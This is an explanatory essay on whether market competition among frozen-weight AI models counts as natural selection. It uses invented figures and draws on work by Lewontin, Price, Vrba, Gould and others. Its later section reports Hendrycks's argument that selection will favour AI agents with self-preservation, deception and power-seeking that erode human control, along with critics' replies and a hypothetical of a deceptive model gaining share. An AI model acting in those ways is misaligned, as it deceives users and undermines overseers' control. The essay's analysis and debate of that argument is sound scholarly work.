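# Selection among existing AI models when no new variants appear

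## What it means for shares to shift among existing types

Natural selection makes some kinds of organism more common than others because they survive and reproduce better. Writers on artificial intelligence have borrowed the idea to describe competition among AI models. A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots and coding assistants, consists mainly of a very large set of numbers called weights, which its developer sets by training. When training stops, the developer can freeze the weights, so that every machine running the model uses the same ones. Frozen models still become more or less widely used as customers switch between them and cloud companies choose which ones to host. It is less clear how much of biological evolution carries over to that competition, since biological evolution also produces new traits, and has done so for billions of years.

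Suppose that four models with frozen weights serve one market. Each starts the year processing 10 billion tokens a day (tokens are the words or pieces of words that models read and write). The models differ in how many of their customers' tasks they complete. Over the year, customers and hosts switch between models, and the market grows. The figures are invented to keep the arithmetic easy.

| Model | Tasks completed | Tokens a day, start | Tokens a day, after a year | Share, start | Share, after a year |
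|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 10 billion | 5 billion | 25% | 6.7% |
| B | 60% | 10 billion | 10 billion | 25% | 13.3% |
| C | 70% | 10 billion | 20 billion | 25% | 26.7% |
| D | 80% | 10 billion | 40 billion | 25% | 53.3% |

The average task completion rate, weighted by tokens, rose from 65% at the start of the year to almost 73% at the end, even though no model improved. The average rose as more of the traffic went to Model D, which completed 80% of its tasks on both the first and last days of the year.

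Levins and Lewontin (1983), in *The Organism as the Subject and Object of Evolution*, called this kind of change variational. The members of a population differ, some kinds persist while others disappear, and the population changes although no member does. In transformational change, by contrast, every member goes through the same alteration. Their example of transformational change was the stars, which age together because each has the same life history. A market in which every developer retrained its model each month would also change this way. Levins and Lewontin thought that, as far as anyone knew, the evolution of living things was the only variational historical process. The four-model market seems to be a counterexample, at least in theory.

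### Types, shares and growth rates

A type is a class of identical competitors. For AI, it comprises all the running copies of one fixed set of weights. A model with frozen weights can still act differently when a customer gives it different instructions or documents. Dalla Riva (2026), in *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, gives a principled reason to count it as the same type. The paper treats a frozen model as a fixed encoding, meaning that the weights determine which states of the world the model can tell apart. Prompts do not add to these distinctions, whereas adapting the model to each task changes the encoding itself. By this reasoning, a model that reads a company's files remains the same type, but a copy that the company trains further on those files becomes a new one. Dalla Riva proved this for an idealised setting and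 ran the experiments on very small models, so the work supports the definition without showing that prompts matter little in practice. Similarly, Levins and Lewontin stressed that one genotype gives rise to many different organisms, depending on where and how each develops.

A type's share is its fraction of total deployment, which the table measures in tokens. If each copy of a given model handles a steady number of tokens, counting running copies instead would give the same growth rates and change the ratio between any two types' shares by a factor that stays constant over time.

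The growth rate of a type, which biologists call its fitness, is how fast its deployment grows. If deployment goes from *N*₀ to *N* in *t* years, the growth rate is ln(*N*/*N*₀)/*t*. For the four models, that gives −0.69, 0, 0.69 and 1.39 per year. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) defines growth in the same way, as the expected logarithm of the factor by which a lineage multiplies, because growth compounds. A type that doubles one year and halves the next is back where it began. Its logarithms, 0.69 and −0.69, add up to zero, while its growth factors, 2 and 0.5, average 1.25, which would wrongly suggest growth.

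Shares shift when growth rates differ. If all four models had doubled, each would have kept its 25% share. In the table, the market grew from 40 to 75 billion tokens, a factor of 1.875. Model C doubled, so its share rose slightly. Model B lost nearly half its share, even though its token count did not fall, because the rest of the market grew. A type gains share exactly when it grows faster than the total. The replicator equation of evolutionary theory expresses this rule in general form.

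Shares can shift among types even when resources are plentiful. In *The Units of Selection*, Lewontin (1970) describes two bacterial strains growing in more broth than they can use. If the strains divide at different speeds, natural selection occurs even though neither takes food from the other. The faster type also doesn't need to leave more offspring per member. In *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, Godfrey-Smith (2007) describes two kinds of cell that both split in two, one every day and the other every second day. Every cell has exactly two offspring, but if the population starts with one of each kind, there are 1,024 fast cells and 32 slow ones after ten days. For AI models, a rate of growth per unit of time is therefore a better measure than the number of copies made per copy. A model that hosts can install in an hour may outgrow one that takes them a week, regardless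 of how useful each is to customers.

A type's growth rate can change with its setting. Lewontin reports test-tube experiments by Spiegelman and colleagues, who supplied an enzyme that copies RNA, a molecule that carries genetic information. With a chemical inhibitor in the mixture, the original RNA doubled every 4.1 minutes and a resistant mutant every 2.0 minutes. Without the inhibitor, both doubled every minute, so the mutant had no advantage. A change in setting can also reorder types. Among the fruit-fly genotypes that Levins and Lewontin discuss, one with the third-highest survival at 14°C had the lowest at 26°C. Similarly, a price cut or a shift in demand from translation to programming could reorder four AI models without any change to their weights.

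### Existing and new variation

The differences among the four models all existed in January, so they are existing variation. New variation consists of types that arise later, by mutation or recombination in organisms and by training or design in AI. In Spiegelman's test tubes, copying also produced new variation, because the enzyme sometimes made mistakes that created new kinds of molecules. In AI, copying and variation are separate processes. As Lo and Zhao (2026) write in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, AI systems "replicate through deployment, vary through training". A host who starts another thousand copies of model D enlarges an existing type. A new type enters the market only when a developer trains again or a customer alters the weights, and strong sales of D don't require either of them to do so.

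Writers use the word "variation" both for existing differences and for the capacity to produce new ones, which causes confusion. *Flawed in Nature, Perfect through Evolution* (2026) claims that heritable variation is not naturally present in modern AI systems because many models are single, monolithic entities that cannot generate it. This fairly describes a frozen model taken alone, but a market of several frozen models can still have variation, and the models in the table vary a great deal.

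A model can be built to produce its own new variants. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) describes a small language model that copies itself from a "genome", a program written by a much larger model, and passes changes in the genome to its descendants. The researchers had inheritance and variation but at first could not observe selection, because their simplest ancestor already copied itself too well to leave room for improvement. They then built a deliberately poor copier and let it evolve in a population. In commercial deployment, by contrast, copying is perfect and so adds no variation, but the unequal success of different models is easy to see.

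### Lewontin's three conditions

Biologists and philosophers often reduce evolution by natural selection to a short list of conditions, and the list they cite most comes from Lewontin. In the form that he later settled on, it has three parts:

- Variation: members of the population differ in their traits.
- Heredity: offspring resemble their parents more than they resemble unrelated individuals.
- Differential reproduction: different variants leave different numbers of offspring.

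When all three conditions hold for a trait, that trait should change in the population. The 1970 version required fitness itself to be heritable, and Godfrey-Smith explains why dropping that requirement was wise. If tall parents have more children and height runs in families, the next generation will be taller even if height has no effect on reproduction after that. The same goes for a model that attracts many customers for only one year.

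Lewontin specified no mechanism of inheritance, and he applied his conditions to molecules, cells and whole populations as well as organisms. The four models meet these conditions. They vary in the share of tasks they complete, from 50% to 80%. Heredity is perfect, because copying the weights to a new server produces the same model. Heritability, measured as the slope of the line that best predicts offspring from parents, is therefore 1. D grew fourfold while A declined, so the models also reproduce at different rates.

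There are two reasons to doubt this. The first is that AI models do not copy themselves, since companies copy them to meet customer demand. But Spiegelman's RNA also needed help to be copied, and Godfrey-Smith sees no theoretical importance in the line between natural and artificial selection, because preference and choice play a part in many cases that everyone calls natural. The second is that a change in share may not involve any reproduction. Godfrey-Smith considers a population in which one type dies faster of disease and no one has offspring. He is inclined to call such culling part of evolution by natural selection but not a complete case of it, though he also thinks it pointless to ask for the smallest fragment that deserves the name. A market would fall into that grey area if hosts only switched models off, but not if they also started new copies.

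Exact copying turns out to be the easiest case for the three conditions. They can fail, as Godfrey-Smith shows, when offspring tend to fall short of their parents. He borrows from the philosopher Robert Brandon a numerical example in which a trait is heritable and its owners do better, and yet the population stays the same, because a downward drift in inheritance exactly cancels the gain. Copies of frozen weights have no such drift. The Price equation, a general accounting identity for evolutionary change, makes this visible:

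change in the average of *Z* = Cov(*w*, *Z*) + E(*w*Δ*Z*)

Here *Z* is the trait, *w* is a type's growth factor divided by the population's average growth factor, and Δ*Z* is the difference between parent and offspring. The first term on the right is the covariance of success with the trait, which is positive when types with more of the trait tend to grow faster. The second is the average change in the trait during copying, weighted by success. For the four models, the growth factors of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 average 1.875, and the covariance is 7.67 percentage points. The copying term is zero, so the whole rise from 65% to 72.67% comes from changes in the existing models' shares.

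The three conditions require that differences exist, whatever their source. Even if no new variants appear, a population can satisfy them for as long as its differences last. Godfrey-Smith explicitly intends this broad category to include more than cumulative selection, in which one improvement builds on another.

### Open-ended adaptation

Open-ended adaptation is the continued production of new, better-suited traits, with no limit set by the starting population. The idea comes from artificial life, a field where researchers build lifelike systems, often in software, to learn what living things have in common. According to *Open-Ended Artificial Evolution*, Tierra and Avida, two simulated worlds of self-copying programs, produced a rich diversity of organisms at first but gradually stopped producing new kinds. Researchers have been asking since then what the two worlds lacked.

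*Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* (2025) acknowledges that artificial life researchers do not fully agree on a definition of open-ended evolution. It gives one close to the definition above, the ongoing production of novel, adaptive structures with no intrinsic upper bound on diversity or complexity. Researchers disagree partly over whether novelty has to be useful. The formal definition by Adams and colleagues, which *PEPA* (2026) summarises, does not require adaptation. It requires only that a system's path, or the path of its rules, go without repeating for longer than an equivalent isolated system would take to return to an earlier state. A market whose four shares kept changing indefinitely without repeating might come close to meeting this definition, even if no new model appeared.

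Others want the novelty to matter but have trouble defining what makes it matter. In *An Overview of Open-Ended Evolution*, Packard, Bedau and colleagues (2019) report that a workshop in York listed the "ongoing generation of new adaptations" as one kind of open-endedness, alongside new kinds of entities and growing complexity. Their own shorter list includes adaptations under "interesting new kinds of entities and interactions". They admit that "interesting" is vague and subjective, but they could not simply drop the word, because one model they review, by Hintze, keeps generating new entities that are statistically very similar. They also report that they did not reach a consensus on the best categories. *TerraLingua* (2026) gives a more basic reason for the difficulty, which is that most definitions require researchers to choose in advance which entities and dimensions to measure, while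 an open-ended system produces novelty along dimensions that nobody can fully anticipate.

Requiring better-suited traits takes a side in this dispute by not counting variety and complexity for their own sake. That seems right for a market where buyers pay for what a model can do, but the measurement problem remains. In the four-model case, the only recorded trait is the percentage of tasks completed, so an ability that none of those tasks required would go unnoticed.

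The table doesn't show what caused the shift. Model D may have grown because it completes more tasks, or because its developer signed a contract with the largest host. Philosophers of biology use "sorting" to describe unequal success without naming its cause, and "selection" when a difference between the competitors causes it. The numbers are consistent with either. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) applies Lewontin's three conditions to AI agents, and *Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) argues with a critic about how close AI has come to a dangerous Darwinian regime. It is still unsettled whether a market that meets the three conditions will keep producing abilities that none of its models had at the start.

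## Why unequal success is not always selection

Token counts alone cannot explain Model D's gain, just as counts of fossil species cannot explain why one group multiplied while its relatives dwindled.

The palaeontologists Vrba and Gould (1986), in *The hierarchical expansion of sorting and selection*, argued that biologists should not equate sorting with selection, because selection is only one of several processes that can produce sorting. They granted that confusing the two would rarely do harm if selection among organisms regulated all non-random evolutionary change, since sorting would then reliably indicate a single cause. But genes, organisms and species all arise and disappear, and events at one of these levels can determine what survives at another.

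### Four routes to the same pattern

Vrba and Gould traced sorting to three kinds of non-random cause: selection at the level where the biologist is counting (the focal level), causes at a higher level (downward causation), and causes at a lower level (upward causation). Lloyd and Gould's *Species selection on variability* (1993) adds chance.

Marine snails are a possible example of selection at the focal level when that level is the species. Some snail species have larvae that drift in the plankton, and others do not. Populations without drifting larvae tend to become isolated from one another, and isolated populations can turn into separate species. *Stephen Jay Gould on species selection* (Lieberman and Vrba, 2005) recounts that several palaeontologists therefore predicted that species without drifting larvae would become more numerous over time. The individual snails need not be any fitter.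 Their species split more often because each consists of scattered populations, which is a property of the species rather than of any single snail.

African antelopes illustrate upward causation. The group that includes wildebeest and hartebeest has produced many more species than its close relatives, the impalas. In *Hierarchy Theory, Selection, and Sorting*, Lieberman and Vrba (1995) attribute this to how individual animals use resources, since wildebeest and hartebeest are ecological specialists and impalas are generalists. Vrba called this explanation the effect hypothesis, because the sorting of species is a side effect of how individual animals live. She estimated that the two groups contain about the same number of animals, so the wildebeest group is more successful only in number of species. Similarly, an AI company with ten models might process no more tokens than a company with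 one.

For downward causation, the focal level has to be the organism. *Models of Group Selection* (Mayo and Gilinsky, 1987) discusses a much-cited case in house mice, which mate only within small local groups. Males with two copies of a gene called the t-allele are sterile. If every male in a group is sterile, the females leave no offspring and the group dies out. An identical female in another group could breed normally, so the make-up of the group explains why one succeeds and the other fails.

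Unequal success can result from chance. In *Two Ways of Thinking about Fitness and Natural Selection*, Matthen and Ariew (2002) imagine two organisms that differ only in eyesight. If the one with worse eyesight falls off a cliff, its poor eyesight was the cause. If lightning kills the one with better eyesight, the genes for good eyesight become slightly rarer, although lightning is no more likely to strike one than the other.

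A trend can also arise with little help from sorting. In one family of marine snails, the turritellids, species without drifting larvae outnumber the others by two or three to one, which researchers had attributed to species selection. To test this, Lieberman and colleagues built a family tree from part of a mitochondrial gene and marked each species' type of larva on it. They found that the ancestral snails had drifting larvae, and that lineages had lost them at least twice and seldom, if ever, regained them. One-way conversion could produce the ratio by itself, so Lieberman and Vrba conclude that species selection played at most a minor part. Similarly, if developers often add image processing to AI models that lack it and almost never remove it, models that can process images will become more common even if they are no more successful than the rest.

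### When is selection at a level real?

In both the antelope and snail cases, some lineages produce more species than others because of something that individual animals do. This raises a question that divided Gould from Vrba for much of Gould's career: why should one case be a candidate for species selection and the other a side effect?

Vrba's answer depends on the kind of trait. Vrba and Eldredge, in *Individuals, hierarchies and processes* (1984), distinguish aggregate traits, which are statistics of a thing's parts, from emergent traits, which arise from how the parts are organised. Lieberman and Vrba explain that a leopard's spots are emergent at the level of the leopard, since no cell is spotted, even though cells produce the spots. Scattered populations are emergent at the level of the species. On Vrba's view, selection at a level requires heritable, varying traits that are emergent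 at that level and that cause differences in birth or death through their interaction with the environment. The snails might pass this test, but the antelopes fail it because a preference for certain habitats belongs to each antelope, and the species merely has the average.

Lloyd and Gould thought that this asked too much. They define an interactor as an entity that meets its environment through some trait, with its expected survival and reproduction depending at least partly on the encounter. The trait can be emergent or a plain average, but the fitness must belong to the level in question. To test whether it does, a biologist first accounts for selection among individuals, then looks for a remaining link between the kind of group and its success. If the traits and fitnesses of the members fully explain the success of groups, calling it group selection as well would count the same selection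 twice. If a link remains, there is also selection among groups. The method requires data about the groups themselves, and Lloyd and Gould object to biologists who stop at the individual level without checking for such a link.

Their test case is another family of snails, the volutids. Some volutid species were generalists, and others were specialists adapted to narrow conditions. The specialists formed new species much faster and also went extinct faster, but the generalists disappeared completely. A critic could explain this by the way the larvae fed, which isolated the populations, and conclude that there was no species selection. Lloyd and Gould reply that a lineage that splits often holds more genetic variability, and so has more chances that at least one of its species will survive a change in conditions. An individual snail can't be variable in this sense. They offer this as one possible,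 testable account.

As Lieberman and Vrba pointed out in 2005, Vrba had already counted patterns of variation as emergent traits of a species, provided that descendant species inherit them. So the two sides agree about variability but disagree about the antelopes. Lieberman and Vrba's objection about the antelopes seems to me harder to answer. They argue that in sexually reproducing species, all non-random sorting caused by heritable differences involves a fitness that is emergent at the species level. If they are right, Lloyd and Gould's test excludes only sorting by chance.

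The disagreement is partly about words, since both sides agree on the facts about the antelopes. But Lloyd and Gould concede that many selection processes produce no adaptations, and that Vrba's stricter rule picks out the cases that could produce them at the species level. A shift that counts as selection only in Lloyd and Gould's broad sense is therefore weak evidence that anything is becoming better designed.

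Gould had held both positions. Lieberman and Vrba, who was herself a party to the dispute, divide his thirty years of writing on species selection into three phases. In 1972 Niles Eldredge and Gould proposed punctuated equilibrium, the theory that species appear abruptly and then stay much the same. If species rarely change, long-term trends must come from the unequal success of species, much as a market of frozen models can change only through their shares. At first Gould called any such unequal success species selection. In 1982 he recommended keeping the term for selection on species-level properties, although the same paper also introduced species selection "in the broad sense". His 1986 paper with Vrba took the strict view. By 1990 he was wavering, and from 1993 he defended the broad definition.

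Gould made the last change because he thought that the broad definition was closer to how biologists identify selection among organisms, that the strict one left too few cases, and that it was hard to prove a trait truly emergent. He wrote in 2002 that no other subject in evolutionary theory "has so engaged and confused me". Gould and Lloyd (1999), in *Individuality and adaptation across levels of selection*, also held that interactors, rather than replicators (the things that get copied), are the causal units of selection. For AI, hosts copy the weights, while customers encounter a running model, with its price and its place in a menu.

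*The case for species selection* (Simpson 2016) argues for dropping the idea of species sorting. If the fitness of organisms caused the fitness of species, the two should vary together, and Simpson finds no evidence that they do. That would leave only species selection and chance to explain unequal success among species. The argument rests on observations of cells, organisms and species, so it doesn't carry over to AI, where a model's cost depends on its parts and its placement depends on its developer.

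### Selection of a thing and selection for a property

Even when selection is at work, it may be unclear which property it favours. The philosopher Elliott Sober illustrated this with his young son's toy, in a passage from his 1984 book that the blog post *Is Hodges' model a selection machine?* (2017) reproduces. The toy is a closed cylinder containing a stack of discs, with large holes in the top disc and smaller holes in each disc below. When the child shakes it, balls of different sizes fall through until the holes are too small for them, and the smallest balls end up at the bottom.

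*From Toys to Games* notes that the balls also differ in colour. If all the smallest ones are green, the toy selects green balls, but it selects for small size. A large ball painted green would stay near the top. Selection *of* refers to whatever ends up at the bottom, and selection *for* refers to the property that got it there.

The same could happen to Model D. Suppose it completes the most tasks and also writes the longest answers, and customers choose it for the completed tasks. The market then selects a long-winded model without selecting for long-windedness. If a rival later completes as many tasks in half the words, long answers will lose their advantage, provided customers wanted only the completed tasks. A forecaster who expected answers to keep getting longer would then be wrong.

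Jerry Fodor and Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini argued in *What Darwin Got Wrong* that if two traits are perfectly correlated in a population, there cannot be selection for one and not the other. *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws* (Sober 2010) disputes this. In an earlier exchange with Fodor, Sober observed that the argument would make it futile for biologists to test experimentally which traits selection favours, and he took that as a reason to reject its premises. If every small ball in the toy is green, watching it cannot show whether size or colour matters, but repainting some of the balls can. AI developers are well placed to run a similar test, since they can instruct a frozen model to write shorter answers and see whether customers leave.

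### Does fitness cause anything?

Matthen and Ariew raise a more basic objection. They argue that biologists use "fitness" in two ways. In its everyday sense, it means an organism's overall competitive advantage, which results from its heritable traits. In population genetics, it means the expected rate at which a type will increase. Fitness in this second sense is an estimate of the increase, so it cannot cause the increase or explain why it happened.

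They illustrate the point with an account that holds $100 in each of two funds. Fund A grows by 6% a year and fund B by 2%, so the account starts out growing at 4%. A year later A holds $106 and B holds $102, and the account's growth rate has risen to 4.04%. After 39 years A holds about $970 and B about $216, and the rate is nearly 5.3%. Neither fund's own rate has changed, but the account's rate rises because the faster fund makes up more and more of it. This happens whatever made that fund grow faster. Matthen and Ariew regard selection as this kind of statistical result, a sum over many individual births and deaths. If they are right, Vrba and Gould's distinction is hard to maintain, because selection cannot explain sorting if it is only a name for the total of those births and deaths.

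Matthen and Ariew criticize Sober's comparison of evolution to Newtonian mechanics, in which selection, mutation, migration and chance act like separate forces that add up to a total. Adding forces requires a common unit, and they think evolution has none. They imagine a species that cares for its young, resists malaria, and is rather weak but very quick. Nobody knows how to combine these traits into one measure of fitness, so biologists estimate overall fitness by counting offspring. Chance is not a force either. Four tosses of a fair coin are six times as likely to give two heads as four, but the same coin and the same way of tossing explain both results, with no extra force acting when all four land heads. Matthen and Ariew conclude that one generally cannot say how much of a single history was due to chance.

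Philosophers who regard selection as a cause, often called causalists, can grant much of this. Lloyd and Gould had already described fitness as the "representation, in an evolutionary model, of the process of selection". On their account, the process is the interaction between a trait and its surroundings. A fitness value can summarise a change without causing it, because the cause is the difference in traits that the value summarises. If every animal had equally good eyesight, falls from cliffs would no longer favour one type over another. Changing the difference in eyesight changes what happens to the population, which is what people ordinarily mean by a cause.

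Matthen and Ariew allow that fitness values may count as probabilistic causes in a weak sense, but they deny that selection is a process separate from the births and deaths. That dispute is still open, but both sides can agree that model D's growth rate of 1.39 per year doesn't explain its success, and this matters more for a market of AI models. The covariance of 7.67 percentage points between task completion and growth doesn't explain it either. It would be just as large if D had won its customers through a contract, because the Price equation only breaks down the change without identifying its cause. Explaining D's success requires changing something and observing the effect on market shares.

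### Finding out why an AI model gained share

If we take the type as the focal level for AI, the components developers use to build a model are below it, and the model's family and the company that sells the model are above it.

Suppose first that users prefer D's answers. This is selection at the focal level, and a host can detect it by holding price and placement fixed. The host could offer all four models at one price, hide their names, and randomize which one appears first. If D still gains share, something about D itself is responsible. The host should measure which model customers return to over weeks, since people may like an answer at first and later find that it was wrong. To learn which property they prefer, the host would then have to vary one property at a time, such as answer length.

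Perhaps instead the developer cut D's price or made it the default. The cause then lies above the model, as it did for the female mice, and an identical model from a company with less money or a smaller audience might have failed. One can test this by keeping the price and menu position the same and changing the weights. If the share stays with the position, the position was the cause. Price is harder to classify. A developer may cut a price because investors are paying for growth, or because the model needs less computing power than its rivals, and in the second case the weights explain the low price. Comparing the price with the cost of running the model would help to distinguish the two cases. A price cut may also result from selection among companies, even if there is none among models.

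A component can also cause unequal success. For example, a family of models may share a design feature that reduces the memory needed for each request, so hosts can serve more users with the same chips. An engineer could test this by replacing the feature with one that uses more memory but produces the same answers, keeping customer prices the same, and seeing whether hosts lose interest. Because every model in the family has the feature, it can explain why the family gained on other families but not why one member gained on the rest. Once competitors copy the feature, it will no longer explain further gains.

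Vrba and Lloyd would probably classify this case differently. A model's running cost is roughly the sum of the costs of its parts, which makes it an aggregate trait, so on Vrba's rule the success of the models would be a side effect. On Lloyd and Gould's rule, the answer depends on whether the component's own success fully explains the models' success. It does if the component saves the same amount wherever developers install it, but if it saves money only in combination with a particular design, the whole model matters. Either way, the saving is built into the weights and stays with the model on any host, unlike a place at the top of a menu, so the shift is selection among models in a broad sense.

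Model families can also succeed in more than one way. Mayo and Gilinsky imagine groups of flying beetles and groups of flightless ones. The flying beetles have more offspring each, but a flightless group founds 100 new groups on average, while a flying group founds 10. Mayo and Gilinsky think that only the founding of new groups can reveal selection among groups as a separate process. In AI, a family whose weights anyone may download and retrain could give rise to hundreds of new models while processing fewer tokens than a closed rival, so which family is more successful depends on whether one counts tokens or descendants.

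Luck can also make equally good models succeed unequally. Suppose that 20 customers of equal size each pick one of four equally good models at random. A model can expect five customers, or a 25% share, but the standard deviation is about two customers, nearly 10 percentage points of share, so one of the four could easily look like a winner. With 20,000 such customers, the standard deviation shrinks to 0.3 points, and a gain of 10 points by chance would be almost impossible. A host could test for luck by dividing its customers at random into many separate groups, offering each group the same models on the same terms, and checking whether the same model wins every time. A market that has run only once, with a few very large customers, gives much weaker evidence. Matthen and Ariew made a similar point about single histories.

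Their doubts about adding up causes apply here as well. Take an invented experiment in which a company varies both the weights behind a menu entry and whether the entry is the default:

| | Not the default | Default |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker model's weights | 20% share | 40% share |
| Model D's weights | 30% share | 70% share |

Both the weights and the default setting are causes, because changing either one changes the share. Together they add 50 points. If the company installs the better weights first, the weights add 10 points and the default adds 40. If it changes the default first, the default adds 20 and the weights add 30. So quality made a difference, but there is no single answer to how much of the gain came from it.

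### The cause of a shift and the supply of new types

None of these tests shows whether new types are appearing, which is a separate question from what caused a shift. Customers can choose strictly on quality among four models that never change, and developers can release new models every week in a market where placement alone determines which models succeed. The turritellid snails were close to the second case, since new kinds of species kept arising but selection among species did little. The upper row of the table below includes both subset selection, which only keeps or enlarges some of the existing types, and successor selection, which acts on types that leave modified descendants.

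| | No new variants | New variants arise |
|---|---|---|
| **Selection among models causes the shift** | Customers pay the same price for any of four frozen models and move to the one that completes the most tasks. | Customers choose in the same way, and developers train new models from the ones that customers chose, with changes that no earlier model had. |
| **Something else causes the shift** | A host makes one of four frozen models its default. Users would have been equally happy with any of them and leave the setting alone. | Developers keep releasing retrained models and move every customer to the newest one on the day it comes out, whether or not anyone prefers it. |

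## Whether competition among AI models is evolution that builds new traits

When customers switch to the best of four frozen models, they change how common each model is. If a developer then trains a new model from the popular one, that adds a new variant to the market. Biologists and economists call both processes "selection", and much of the argument over whether AI models evolve depends on which one a writer means.

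### Selection that keeps and selection that builds

George Price, the geneticist behind the Price equation, hoped that one mathematical theory could cover every kind of selection, much as communication theory covers every kind of message. *The Nature of Selection*, published in 1995, twenty years after his death, points out that selection happens in many places that have nothing to do with genes. When a chemist recrystallises a substance, pure and well-formed crystals grow while irregular ones dissolve. People who learn by trial and error keep the responses that worked. Firms and products rise and fall.

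His definition compares two sets, which in the four-model market are the traffic at the start of the year and the traffic at the end. Each item in the first set corresponds to an item in the second, and each comes in some amount. Selection has occurred with respect to a property if the ratio of the later amount to the earlier one depends on that property in a non-random way. The four models' ratios rise with the percentage of tasks they complete. Unless that pattern is due to chance, selection has occurred in the market, whether or not anything new appeared during the year. Recrystallising the crystals also counts as selection, although it makes the sample purer without making a new substance.

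Biologists can define evolution broadly enough to include populations whose members never reproduce. *A niche construction-based approach to evolution by natural selection without reproduction* treats Darwinian evolution as change in the distribution of variation over time, provided that the change comes from interactions with the environment that affect fitness. On that definition, frozen AI models evolve whenever customers prefer some to others, so a forecaster can't tell from the word "evolution" whether new abilities will appear.

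The economists Geoffrey Hodgson and Thorbjørn Knudsen started from Price's definition and divided selection in two. In subset selection, competition eliminates some members of a population and leaves the rest as they were. In successor selection, members also replicate, and they do so imperfectly, so each round brings new variation. (The second term comes from their 2010 book *Darwin's Conjecture*. In a 2006 article, *The Nature and Units of Social Selection*, they called it generative selection.)

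Suppose a recession bankrupts the least efficient bakeries in a city. The average cost of a loaf falls even if no surviving bakery changes anything. This is subset selection. If the surviving bakers also train apprentices who open their own shops and alter the methods they learned, successor selection occurs as well. Hodgson and Knudsen concluded that subset selection uses up variation and eventually stops, while successor selection can in principle continue indefinitely.

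The four-model market does not fit either definition neatly. Hodgson and Knudsen's subset selection only eliminates, but hosts in this market switch off copies of Model A and also start new copies of Model D. Because these copies are exact, they add no variation, so as in subset selection, the average completion rate can approach Model D's 80% but can't exceed it.

### What selection explains

Philosophers of biology came to the same problem by asking what natural selection explains. In his 1984 book *The Nature of Selection*, Elliott Sober took the narrow view that it explains why a trait is common in a population but not why an individual has it. He compared it to the admission rule of a classroom that accepts only children who read at a certain level. The rule explains why everyone in the room reads at that level, but to find out why a particular child does, one would have to ask about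 the child's parents and teachers.

Karen Neander disagreed in *What Does Natural Selection Explain?* (1988) and again in *Pruning the Tree of Life* (1995). Her reply concerns complex traits, such as eyes, which need many successive changes. Selection makes an early change common, so a later change is more likely to occur in an organism that already has the early one, even though selection does not cause the mutations. Selection therefore helps explain how the complex trait came to exist, as well as how it spread.

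A numerical example illustrates her point. Suppose that a trait needs change 1 and then change 2, that a population has a million members, and that change 2 occurs in one birth in a million. If change 1 gives no advantage, a single carrier will leave one descendant per generation on average, and the chance that change 2 arises in a carrier is about one in a million per generation. If selection has spread change 1 to the whole population, there are a million carriers, and on average one of them acquires change 2 in each generation, which is a million times the rate without selection.

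The chance that change 2 arises among the carriers is the number of carriers multiplied by the rate at which change 2 occurs. If that rate is zero, the chance is zero however many carriers there are. So Neander's argument works only where new variation keeps arising in the types that selection has already favoured. It does not show that competition among a fixed set of types can produce a trait that none of them had. Neander never claimed this, since she was writing about organisms, in which mutation never stops.

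Sober defended his position in 1995, and he and Neander were partly answering different questions. He was asking why a particular animal has the trait, and she was asking how the trait arose at all. Godfrey-Smith's 2009 book *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* helps to separate these questions by distinguishing two kinds of explanation. A distribution explanation takes the variants as given and accounts for why some are common and others rare, while an origin explanation accounts for how a population came to contain a variant. Godfrey-Smith agreed with Neander that selection can be part of an origin explanation, because by making an intermediate form common it creates more places where the next mutation could happen.

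Every bacterial cell division is an opportunity for a new variant to arise. Among AI models, only further training or alteration of the weights provides that opportunity, so D's growth creates no new ones by itself. If D's developer lets anyone download the weights, a more popular model will probably attract more people who modify it, and Neander's mechanism can operate. If the weights are private, only the developer can make the next change. Popularity then helps by bringing in money, but four times the traffic may not pay for four times as many training runs.

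### Hendrycks's argument from Lewontin's conditions

Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, gave the evolutionary argument about AI its best-known form in a 2023 paper. In his lecture slides *Introduction to ML Safety* (2024), he reduced it to three steps: evolution by natural selection gives rise to selfish behaviour; natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development; therefore, future AI agents will have selfish tendencies, which will erode human control. He also suggests that selfishness should win because self-preservation, deception and seeking power all help information to propagate.

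Hendrycks used Lewontin's three conditions to argue that natural selection applies to AI. Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich, two philosophers who reject his conclusion, write in *The Selfish Machine?* (2025) that he considered the conditions met because there are multiple AI systems, they will differ in fitness, and people will keep and copy some of their features more than others. They add that he, like Godfrey-Smith, set aside the difference between natural and artificial selection.

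Competition among existing AI models can make a trait more common, but it can't build a new one if no new variants appear. If Model D were the most deceptive of the four and gained market share for that reason, deception would become more common in the market over the year without any new model. But D would be exactly as deceptive in December as in January, and the trend would stop once D had the whole market.

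As Boudry and Friederich retell it, Hendrycks argued that AI systems would pass through generations far faster than organisms do, and that selection could produce complex adaptations in them very quickly. This requires a steady supply of new variants, each building on the last. Lewontin's conditions don't guarantee that supply. Hendrycks's assumption rests on his plain expectation that companies would keep developing new systems, which isn't a strange one. Boudry and Friederich object that he left unclear whether the new variants would come from copying errors or from designers, and whether the changes would be small or large.

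### Darwinian spaces and domestication

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions, but they object that the conditions are a minimum, and that a process can meet them while having little else in common with the evolution of animals and plants. To compare AI development with biological evolution, they use the Darwinian space, another idea from Godfrey-Smith's 2009 book. Every evolving population has a position in this imaginary space, and its dimensions are features that come in degrees. They include how faithfully members replicate, whether some parts of an organism specialise in reproduction, how far success depends on a member's own characteristics rather than accident, and how smooth the fitness landscape is, meaning whether small changes in traits bring small changes in success.

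Populations near one corner of this space are paradigm cases of Darwinian evolution. They have an abundant source of variation, a fairly smooth landscape, and replication that is very accurate but still allows mutations. Other populations are marginal. Boudry and Friederich give these examples:

- slime moulds, which have no clear division between reproductive cells and the rest of the body
- cells growing inside an animal, some of which outlast others for reasons unrelated to fitness
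- empires and societies, which grow at different rates without clearly defined births
- most computer viruses, which spread at different rates but have no source of variation in the form of mutation or recombination

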